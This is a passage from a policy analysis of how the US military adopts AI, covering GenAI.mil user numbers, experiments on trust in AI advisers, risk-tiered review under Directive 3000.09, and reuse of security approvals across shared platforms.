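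Very few documented cases exist of units giving up a working AI tool because of its paperwork, and this one fits only partly. The damage from paperwork is more visible earlier, when developers wait for a toolkit or, like Task Force 59, design their way around the process. The record may also undercount these cases, since a unit that looks at the forms and never applies will not appear in any list of abandoned tools.

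### Unapproved tools and degraded ones

Another common worry is that people who cannot get an approved chatbot will use an unapproved one, since much of the AI that civilians use is free to anyone with a phone. A chatbot could help with much of their paperwork. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, described the Defense Department as "a world of paper", full of rigid forms and talking points that must be formatted just right. Kahn favored giving its staff the same AI capabilities that civilians have in everyday life.

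Solid evidence of how often service members use commercial chatbots for work against the rules is lacking. Those who do have little reason to report it, and a personal phone leaves no trace on a military network. The department could learn something from its own traffic logs. If visits to commercial AI sites from its computers fell sharply after GenAI.mil opened, that would suggest that people had been using them because they had no official tool. If the visits continued, the official tool would probably be missing something that users wanted.

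There is also little evidence that restrictions are why units leave the tools unused, though one restriction clearly matters. At launch, the Pentagon designed GenAI.mil for unclassified information, including sensitive unclassified information, so a planner working on a classified network could not use it for the plan itself. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the department would extend the commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A rise in operational use after that move would be the kind of evidence described in the table.

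The department's leaders have complained about a different restriction, the limits suppliers place on how their models are used. GAO notes that under the January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI now includes choosing models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. Yet the model at the center of that complaint, Anthropic's Claude, seems to have been popular with its operators. Steckler reports that, according to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, computer vision, an older form of AI that recognizes objects in images, had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. These figures don't show how many targets were correct. Still, users do not seem to have abandoned Claude because of its maker's limits. The threat to its use came from the Pentagon's leadership, which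 moved to blacklist Anthropic.

### What the GenAI.mil figures count

GenAI.mil appears to have overcome hesitancy about using AI. Mazol said that about 80,000 people in the Department of Defense were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported that the platform passed one million users within two months of launch. It had 1.3 million after five months, according to a Pentagon press release that DefenseScoop quoted in May 2026. The department put the number at over 1.6 million after six months, and in September Mazol put it at 1.7 million out of a workforce of three million.

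It is hard to say what caused the growth because several things changed at once. The platform was available to everyone and no unit had to seek its own approval, which supports the idea that the approval burden had been holding people back. The commercial models were also much better than the "homebrew, bespoke models" that Mazol said had preceded them, and rival tools were closing. In a message the Department of Defense published, Hegseth told staff, "I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it". The user count includes anyone who logged in just once to comply.

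The press has also muddled the totals. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users. That is almost certainly the number of people who had ever used the platform, since Mazol said three months later that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". The September figures also conflict. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited a top Pentagon official for a weekly number higher than the total Mazol had given two days before the article appeared. The two figures may count different things, such as accounts and people, or only one may include contractors, who can also use GenAI.mil.

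The most useful of these numbers is Mazol's impression that half a million people use the platform almost daily. That is about one in six of the workforce, which is a lot of people for a platform less than a year old. It suggests that many staff found something they wanted to keep using after the order to log in had lost its effect.

The evidence about missions is much thinner. Harper describes the platform as help with back-office functions and other tasks. A typical example is generating reports for Congress, as described in Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Early users disagreed about the platform's value, and some asked what it added to NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The Department of Defense says the platform has cut many tasks from months to days, but doesn't say which tasks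 or how they were timed. Users have also built hundreds of thousands of AI agents, small programs that carry out tasks with the help of a model, but that total includes any agent that someone built in a training session and never opened again.

Robert Keisler, who directs data science and AI at a Navy research center, complained at a conference in early 2026 that "we do AI for AI's sake" (MeriTalk, 2026). He wanted the department to decide how it would measure a tool's effect before approving its use. GAO says Hegseth's strategy does call for metrics of mission impact. For an AI office assistant, these might be the hours saved on a given form compared with a unit without the tool. For a planning tool, they might be how often staff changed a plan because of its output and whether units opened it on exercises without being told to.

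### Does assurance speed adoption?

The CDAO organized itself around the premise of the Responsible AI Pathway, that trust speeds adoption. According to GAO, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to build that trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. This works only if service members are holding back because they lack trust, evidence of testing changes their minds, and they then use the tool more. Recent experiments provide some information about distrust and the effect of evidence, but they did not track units' use of real tools over time.

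The distrust appears to be real, at least for strikes. In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, and the gap was widest for strikes that would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap, Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), while warning that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result suggests a simple remedy for under-trust, but a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the extra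 strikes are lawful and sensible, so the remedy needs checking against the quality of the system's recommendations.

Distrusting a system can also get people killed. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake, trusting their system when it was wrong.

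Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to testing. In May 2025, they showed 236 West Point cadets pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some cadets read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, while others read that testing was still under way.

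Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when they believed the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when they believed it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. In a comparison group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, the description of testing hardly mattered, with rates of 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The paper's summary table puts the cadets' overall switching rate at 14 percent, well above the cadets' rate under either description, so the near doubling is probably more reliable than the exact levels.

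This is decent support for the Pentagon's theory, because future officers relied more on an adviser described as "extensively tested." But Kahn and colleagues decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong under both descriptions, so that adviser was no better than the other one. The cadets were responding only to the description on their screens. Real test results should increase reliance at least as much, but confident sales claims might too, so the theory produces good outcomes only if the testing behind the claim is honest.

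The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost exactly the rate among the public. This figure probably overstates under-trust, because Kahn and colleagues counted a cadet as rejecting correct advice whenever the cadet did not switch answers. The count seems to include cadets who did not switch because they had already picked the right answer, since its 516 trials are about as many as all the easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice. There must have been many such cadets, given that cadets got 77 percent right in practice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

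Senior officers respond to accuracy too. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems that varied in accuracy, purpose, human control, regulation and other respects. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of accuracy to 0.70 at the highest, a little under half a step on the five-point scale the officers used. Trust was 0.07 higher when AI was used to collect intelligence than when it was used for strikes. International regulation also raised trust, which counts against the assumption that rules deter soldiers from using AI.

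These are modest effects on what officers say about imaginary systems. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) tested whether AI advice changes what people do. In the experiment, 81 Australian officer cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching and chose whether to shoot. In some clips, labels like those of real object-recognition software marked what the stranger wore or carried, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels had a measurable influence on the decisions, though with 81 people a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The paper's explanation, that the cadets could see the stranger for themselves and trusted their own eyes, is plausible. In that situation more assurance would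 probably not have increased use, because the tool gave people information they already had.

There is less evidence for other ways of winning users over. Cadets with more AI education were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, but apparently no more willing to accept good advice, so training may do more to curb over-trust than to overcome reluctance. However, the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training and took the survey three years later, so the comparison cannot establish this. Officials still regard training as the next step. Tomer Atzili, who leads the Navy department's work on frontier AI, told the same conference as Keisler that some staff were reluctant to use AI and others trusted it too much, and that both groups needed to be taught to verify its output.

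The case for involving users in design so far rests on argument rather than data. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, imagines an AI engineer posted to a fighter squadron who begins with scheduling and mission briefs, learns how the unit works and moves on to fuel planning. Operators guide what the engineer builds, and new tools are first used where mistakes would do little harm, so a fuel planner would not be tried out on a transoceanic flight. Such a squadron would plausibly end up with fewer useless tools, and the Shadow might have gone differently if Apache crews had been asked early on what they needed from a drone. But no one has compared squadrons with and without an engineer.

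The effect of commanders' backing is also hard to isolate. Sign-ups rose hugely after Hegseth's order, but the order came with a free, capable product. The Army backed the Shadow for a decade, and crews still left it behind. Lushenko notes that people sometimes come to trust AI by watching others use it, and that pressure to conform is likely to be strong in the military. An order can probably get people to try a tool, but it seems less able to make them rely on one that has disappointed them.

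Maven is the hardest case for the view that assurance must come first. Harper reported in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it, even though it was less accurate than human analysts in the 2024 Army trials. They probably use it because it saves so much labor. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A commander short of analysts may accept considerable doubt about the system in exchange for savings that large.

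JBizNews' *Pentagon's AI Push Faces Human Problem As Soldiers Struggle To Keep Pace* summarizes an interview in which Leonel Garciga, the Army's outgoing chief information officer, said of new tools, "Let's just make it ubiquitously available and see what happens". He named getting people to adapt as the main obstacle. Wide release seems sensible for a chatbot that drafts memos, and GenAI.mil's half a million regular users are evidence for it. But it is a poor way to introduce a tool that recommends targets, because users can find such a tool fast and convenient long before anyone knows how often it is wrong.

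The evidence so far partly supports the claim that assurance speeds adoption. Proof of testing makes officers somewhat more willing to rely on a tool, and it probably matters most when the user cannot check the answer and a mistake would be serious, as on the warship. It does little to increase the use of a tool that people don't need, and people will adopt a very useful one without it. Because tools usually reach units in stages, the Pentagon could find out more at little cost. It could give some units the software with the test results and a day of practice, give others the software alone, and compare how often each group used it six months later and how often they were right to use it.

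## Matching the depth of review to the risk of the use

If proof of testing matters most where the user cannot check the answer and a mistake would be serious, an armed force should do most of its testing there and quickly approve a chatbot that drafts memos. Officials usually do this by sorting proposed uses of AI into a few risk tiers, based on how much harm a failure could do. Each tier has its own list of what a program must show before anyone relies on the tool.

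### What goes into a tier

Officials classify each use of a model rather than the model itself. The same commercial language model can summarize leave regulations for a personnel clerk and rank targets for a headquarters, and a reviewer can't tell from its test scores alone which job it will do. The Pentagon already categorizes weapons in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

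Four criteria largely determine how much review a use needs. Severity is how bad a plausible failure would be. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. A clerk can correct a wrong date, but nobody can recall a missile. Time to intervene varies widely, since people may have a day to catch a bad fuel plan before takeoff, while a missile-defense crew has seconds. Scale is how often the same flaw repeats. A model that serves a whole theater can make the same mistake everywhere at once, while a tired analyst's mistakes are limited to that analyst's work. Central Command's roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign averaged one every minute and a half.

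An enemy may also want a system to fail. Gallego warned Hegseth that a foreign power could deliberately trigger a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system, because the host country might then restrict American bases or overflights. A reviewer who estimates harm from the rate of accidental errors would miss this risk.

A scheme built on these criteria might have four tiers, with each row adding to the requirements of the row above it.

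| Use | What a failure looks like | What the program has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and summarizing | A wrong date in a memo | A security authorization, a short trial on real paperwork and somewhere to report bad output |
| Planning fuel, repairs or spare parts | Grounded aircraft, wasted money | Error rates on the unit's own data and a named person who answers for the tool |
| Recommending targets to a person who decides | A strike on the wrong people, possibly repeated | Independent tests that include enemy deception, a legal review, trained users and monitoring after release |
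| Selecting and engaging targets without further human action | The same, with less chance of stopping it | Senior approval before development and again before fielding |

### How long a review is worth

A review is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the value the unit loses by waiting. If the review is expected to prevent harm H, and the tool would be worth V a week to the unit, the longest delay worth accepting is H ÷ V weeks. Every figure in the next table is invented, and "unit" there means any common measure of benefit and harm.

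| Invented figures | Drafting assistant | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that review finds and fixes it | 50% | 50% |
| Harm if the flaw stays in | 200 units | 100,000 units |
| Expected harm prevented | 20 units | 5,000 units |
| Value lost per week of delay | 10 units | 50 units |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 2 weeks | 100 weeks |

Two weeks and 100 weeks are upper limits, because a review that long uses up its whole benefit. The best stopping point comes earlier because the first weeks of testing usually find the worst problems. Suppose the first 10 weeks of testing the targeting aid prevent 4,000 units of harm, the next 10 prevent 700, and the remaining 80 prevent only 300. Every 10 weeks of delay loses 500 units of benefit, so the first 10 weeks produce a net gain of 3,500 units and the next 10 a net gain of 200. The last 80 weeks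 would lose 4,000 units to prevent 300. The headquarters should therefore stop at 20 weeks, with a total net gain of 3,700.

On these numbers, the waits that programs report are far too long for the assistant. If its first security authorization takes six months, the office gives up about 260 units of value to avoid 20 units of harm. But the 20 units include only the harm from bad memos, and an assistant that lets an intruder into a shared network harms everyone on it. Security risk therefore needs to be sorted separately. The impact levels used in authorization depend on the information a system handles, so a memo drafter on a secret network may need strict security controls but almost no testing of its prose.

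Hegseth wants officials to weigh these tradeoffs as if the country were at war. War shortens the justified review in some cases. If it makes the targeting aid worth 500 units a week instead of 50 and changes nothing else, the ceiling drops from 100 weeks to 10. But if the aid is worth ten times more only because the headquarters uses it ten times as often, a flaw would also do about ten times the damage, and the ceiling would stay at about 100 weeks. Urgency is a good reason for less review when each use becomes more valuable, for example because a unit will lose its position without the tool, but not when people are simply using the tool more.

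The calculation's inputs are weak, because error rates in real operations and the harm those errors cause are mostly unknown. The ranking of the two tools is more reliable than the ceilings. It would reverse only if an analyst had overstated the harm from the targeting aid and understated the harm from the assistant, both by more than sevenfold. The calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to which tool should get the scarce testers, but a poor way to set a schedule.

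The arithmetic also leaves out harms that a commander may not accept in exchange for any benefit. If lawyers conclude that a force cannot use a weapon without breaking the law of war, the weapon's weekly value is irrelevant. Any set of tiers therefore needs a class of forbidden uses, and the arithmetic applies only to the rest.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's longest-running tier system is for weapons. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a senior review for certain autonomous weapons, in addition to the testing and legal review that other weapons with autonomous functions go through. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, which starts roughly when a program stops exploring designs and begins engineering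 one. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

At the earlier review, the officials look mostly at design and plans. They check that the weapon will finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that testing plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the time of fielding, the program must have tested the weapon against possible enemy action and set up monitoring for changes in the environment or the data. It must also have demonstrated that training and controls let people exercise judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

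The Department of Defense requires testing to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so the required rigor rises with the stakes. The Department takes minimizing failures to mean reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing, a reading that would make review endless.

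Many weapons do not need review by the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, are exempt. A homing missile that locks on after launch can be exempt if crews use it so that it will probably detect only the chosen target. An operator-supervised weapon that targets objects and not people can also be exempt if it defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attack, or if it protects deployed drones. Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt too. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms.

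These exemptions fit the four criteria fairly well. Missile defense leaves no time for a decision on every shot, and destroying an incoming missile hurts nobody. The Patriot is an awkward case. In automatic mode it is a typical supervised defensive weapon and would probably be exempt today. The exemption depends on what a weapon is supposed to shoot at, but in 2003, in the best-known failure of such a weapon, the Patriot shot down crewed aircraft by mistake.

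Outsiders cannot tell how much the senior review achieves. In 2019, seven years after the original directive, a department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that another spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

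Zero reviews could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one. Programs may also have avoided such designs because of the double approval, or described their weapons to fit an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, called the process "incredibly rigorous" but stressed that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Many people evidently thought it did both, and program managers who believe their weapon is illegal will not apply for a review. To reduce the confusion, the 2023 revision added a full-page flow chart showing when a weapon needs review. Experts read the result as a "green light" for robotic weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). If they were right,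 clarifying the rule made programs less hesitant while leaving every check in place.

The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due in early September 2026, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, but the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine. The White House said little about what the update should contain, beyond asking for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, raised the possibility of a radical change in the American approach. But NSPM-11 also calls for rigorous testing, and an update could comply with the memorandum without changing the senior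 review.

### Prohibited uses, principles and sandboxes

Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision-support tools, office software and most intelligence work. The Biden administration tried to cover these with its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which sorted uses by their risk to things such as national security, human rights, privacy and safety. It regulated three categories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. The prohibited uses included some for estimating casualties and detecting a person's emotional state, according to FedScoop. Agencies had to adopt minimum risk-management practices for high-impact uses.

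A list of prohibited uses prevents harm and also saves time, because nobody has to review banned tools. The high-impact category needed more judgment. Its criteria list the values at risk, such as privacy, but not how serious the risk must be, so agencies still had to decide that themselves.

NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum behind the framework, along with the associated guidance, and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. The White House wants the new policy to match the civilian government's AI rules as far as appropriate. Those rules, set out in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also require extra risk management for high-impact uses, so some version of the category will probably survive. NSPM-11 has its own short list of prohibitions, which forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free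 speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The surveillance ban adds little to existing law.

The main AI policy across the UK Ministry of Defence is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936. Its cover note calls for adopting AI "at pace" and, equally, for assuring the ministry's leaders and staff, Parliament and the public that this is happening safely. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published through its Responsible AI Senior Officers, gives an account of the work. The cover note names Parliament and the public as audiences, which sets a different expectation from the Pentagon's refusal to discuss its weapon reviews, although a general report is much easier to publish than a decision on a particular weapon.

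NATO's principles, which call for clear human responsibility, are even more general, so members with different laws and weapons can all accept them. But a principle that applies equally to a chatbot and a missile won't help a reviewer with limited staff decide which to review first.

The CDAO's policy branch starts from individual cases instead. According to GAO, it runs policy "sandboxes" in which officials from several agencies check a use of AI against existing Pentagon policy and look for gaps, risks, and problems with safety or performance. Sandboxes seem well suited to uses that nobody foresaw when writing the categories, such as an AI agent that orders supplies on its own. They could also show that a rule blocks something harmless. With 378 reported uses, the branch can presumably examine only a sample, so the value of the sandboxes depends on whether other programs learn about the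 findings. Another CDAO branch plans to gather and share lessons from Responsible AI tools and could do the same for sandbox findings.

Some narrower Pentagon rules also contain tiers. MeriTalk reports that under the September 2026 software instruction, AI-written code goes through much the same checks as other code, but a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. A memorandum on counter-drone equipment, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, directs officials to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Delay then does less harm, because the unit gets some benefit from the equipment while the review continues.

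### Incentives to sort wrongly

The person who classifies a use by risk often has a stake in the result. A program manager who can describe a weapon as semi-autonomous avoids two rounds of approval by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The directive requires acquisition guidance to make programs document why a weapon is exempt from that review. A working group from the policy, legal and testing offices can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the service or agency in charge asks.

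Security officials, and program managers who fear a later reclassification, have an incentive to classify systems more strictly than necessary. The manager in Carroll's drone-swarm example picked the stricter impact level to be safe. If enough programs do this, top-tier reviewers will have too many cases and give them all the same hurried review, which tiers were supposed to prevent.

Large jumps between tiers make both habits worse. If a slightly riskier use meant slightly more testing, few people would fight over which tier it belonged in. An independent office could also check a random sample of low classifications, which would cost far less than reviewing everything. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division would be the obvious candidate, but it had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't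 always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Tools that change tier

A correct classification can also go out of date when a system's use changes, as when Maven went from spotting objects to ranking targets. A chatbot's use can change in the same way without anyone deciding to expand it. If an analyst asks it to summarize intelligence reports and a colleague pastes the summary into a target file, a low-tier tool is now part of a strike.

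*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking and may switch between human-authorized and AI-run modes as the mission requires. It also warns that models can perform worse in places where they haven't been tested. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might do badly in the tropics.

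The Pentagon's directive handles the switching problem fairly well on paper. It counts a weapon with any autonomous mode as autonomous, even if crews normally use it in another mode, and it bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon beyond its exemption without specific approval. A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. But "substantially", like "significant" in security authorization, is hard to apply to a model that engineers retrain every month, because a year of updates may add up to a substantial change even if no single update looks like one.

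Decision-support tools have no equivalent rule, and even basic monitoring is uncertain. KJZZ reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. Still, an office that doesn't monitor a tool will not notice when its use moves into a different risk tier. A simple safeguard would be for each approval to list the uses it covers and a few that would end it. A headquarters that wanted to put chatbot summaries into target files would then know that it needed new approval.

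### What counts as autonomous

Much of the argument over the directive's update concerns who or what "selects" a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, even though the software that directs many drones may be choosing the targets. The paper would count such software as a weapon system once the software can select and engage targets without further human action. The paper also shows how loosely "autonomy" can be used. It reports that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

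The CSIS definition would leave today's Maven outside the directive as long as a person really selects the targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would go further and make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The extension would cover the tools that now shape the most strikes, but "mission planning" could also include a fuel calculator, and senior review of a fuel calculator would be absurd. The directive would need a middle tier that requires independent testing but not approval of each tool by three officials.

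Simmons-Edler and colleagues would base extra oversight on a system's behavior rather than its label. It would apply when a system depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentification or drift and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight. This test would cover Maven but not the fuel calculator. It would also exclude older rule-based weapons, which they regard as predictable, though the Patriot's record gives reason to doubt this. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions to writing new ones.

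The wording matters more because the April targeting doctrine foresees a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor, as NDTV reported. Under the present directive, a weapon that made this shift would generally no longer count as semi-autonomous, and would need senior review if it was meant for attack rather than defense. If the update redefines "semi-autonomous" to include weapons that humans monitor, the same weapon could skip that review even though its risk hasn't changed.

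"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to pin down, and the directive's glossary does not define it. There is a good argument for leaving it undefined, since a fixed rule would be too strict for a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles or too loose for a staff planning next week's strike. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which sounds stronger but leaves the same question open. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an attempt to settle some of this in law. The Pentagon could keep its flexible phrase and publish what it has required in practice for each class of weapon: how long the operator had, what the operator could see, and whether the operator could stop the attack. Without such examples, a program manager has to guess what the three officials will accept, and a cautious one may design the weapon to qualify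 for an exemption instead.

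## Reusing approvals and shared platforms

Besides matching the depth of a review to the risk of the use, an armed force can save time by reusing earlier reviews. The Pentagon has two ways to do this. With inheritance, developers who build on a shared platform count the platform's already assessed security controls toward their own approval. With reciprocity, one organization accepts another's security assessment instead of doing its own.

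### What an application inherits

A shared platform is a computing environment that the government has already assessed and authorized, where programs can build their own software. Its owner runs the services that nearly every application needs, such as firewalls, logins, activity logs, patches and physical protection of the servers. Assessors check those services once, which is why an application can inherit the 80 percent or more of its controls that Carroll reports. Platforms in turn inherit controls from the cloud they run on.

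Suppose an application needs 300 controls. If the platform covers 80 percent of them, the platform's owner is responsible for 240 and the application's developers for about 60. If the Army, Navy and Air Force all want the application, the total number of checks depends on how many they accept from one another.

| What the three services accept | Checks for one application | Checks for 20 applications |
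|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each assesses everything | 3 × 300 = 900 | 18,000 |
| The platform's controls, but each checks the application | 240 + 3 × 60 = 420 | 3,840 |
| The platform's controls and one check of the application | 240 + 60 = 300 | 1,440 |

Inheritance accounts for 480 of the 600 checks saved for a single application. But the number of checks is a poor guide to the time saved. The 60 remaining controls are specific to the application and probably take more thought than the shared ones. Much of the delay also comes from waiting for an official's decision, and the wait may be just as long for a short package as for a long one. With inheritance alone, the program still has to wait for three decisions. Only reciprocity removes the extra waits.

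Dividing the work between a platform's owner and an application's developers can also go wrong. They share responsibility for some controls, and the authorizing official has to know where each party's duty ends. Second Front, which runs one of these platforms, warns in *Top 5 Things Your Authorizing Official Looks for in an Authorization Package* that a badly drawn boundary can force major rework. Carroll adds that some platform owners upload their evidence into a new program's package, while others leave the program to copy it by hand, and the copies then go out of date. Owners also tend to favor established programs with several years of funding, so a new program may have to compete for the owner's attention before it can compete for the official's.

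### Platform One, Game Warden and GenAI.mil

Platform One belongs to the Air Force, and the Navy and Army have their own equivalents. Development teams build and update applications on these platforms without securing a computing environment themselves, but they still need an ATO for the application. Carroll says program managers and contractors commonly believe that an approved cloud, or another program's ATO, is enough, but each approval covers a single mission.

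Game Warden is a similar commercial platform for companies that want to sell software to the military. According to Second Front's *2F Game Warden*, it is authorized for unclassified and secret systems and for JWICS, the top-secret intelligence network. Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, lists the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Air Force and the Marine Corps among Game Warden's sponsors. After approval, Second Front handles monitoring, vulnerabilities and change requests. But a customer cannot simply take over the platform's ATO, and a government official still decides on each application.

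GenAI.mil takes reuse further because its users don't apply for anything. The platform operates at impact level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified information. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which Kelly (2026) presented in *Gemini for Government* as a way for staff to build custom AI agents for unclassified work. Staff describe a task in ordinary language and the tool builds an agent to do it. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, users could share these agents with their teams "for immediate deployment".

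Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that Pentagon workers built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and ran them 1.1 million times. Popular agents draft after-action reports and estimates of what an operation will require, and a person is supposed to review each draft. The agents run under an existing level 5 authorization instead of 103,000 separate ones, which no office could have issued in that time.

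A new use of GenAI.mil therefore needs no further security decision as long as it uses only unclassified data. Classified work needs a different environment. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in spring 2026 to put their AI on its secret and top-secret networks, but DefenseScoop could not establish which of the companies already had full authorization.

MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 requires components to look to existing software and platforms before they build or buy something new, and to share the code they write. The instruction also forbids staff to enter non-public information into generative AI unless the service runs on the department's systems and the department has approved it. For most staff, that probably means GenAI.mil.

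### Measured time savings

Most of the published figures come from vendors. Second Front advertises an ATO "in as little as 90 days". It also says that one customer, Sustainment, got its accreditation in 58 days, and that another, Integrate, reached a classified environment in under 12 months. AWS says that OpsLab, a Game Warden customer, needed 90 days for accreditation, which normally takes up to two years by AWS's account.

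That comparison sets one success against the longest normal wait. Against the 210-day federal average that the Agriculture Department official gave, OpsLab would have saved about four months rather than 21. None of these accounts makes clear when the measured wait began, and companies do not publish case studies of customers who gave up. OpsLab's spread to 44 Air Force bases is more convincing, and suggests that reuse works reasonably well inside one service. It has reached only two Navy bases, though the Navy may have less use for it.

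GenAI.mil is a less flattering example. Work on a version of ChatGPT for sensitive unclassified information began in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In June an OpenAI official expected it in early July. It went live on August 31, more than six months after work began, even though the platform was already running and had the defense secretary's backing. The House's draft defense bill sets a goal of 30 days for new models on shared platforms. Some of the six months went into building the product, and no public account separates building time from approval time.

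Carroll also points to the intelligence agencies, whose approvals can be faster. They have a single process, one organization to deal with and shared services that programs must use. Carroll gives no approval times for these agencies, so the example supports reuse but doesn't show how much time it saves.

### Why officials repeat each other's work

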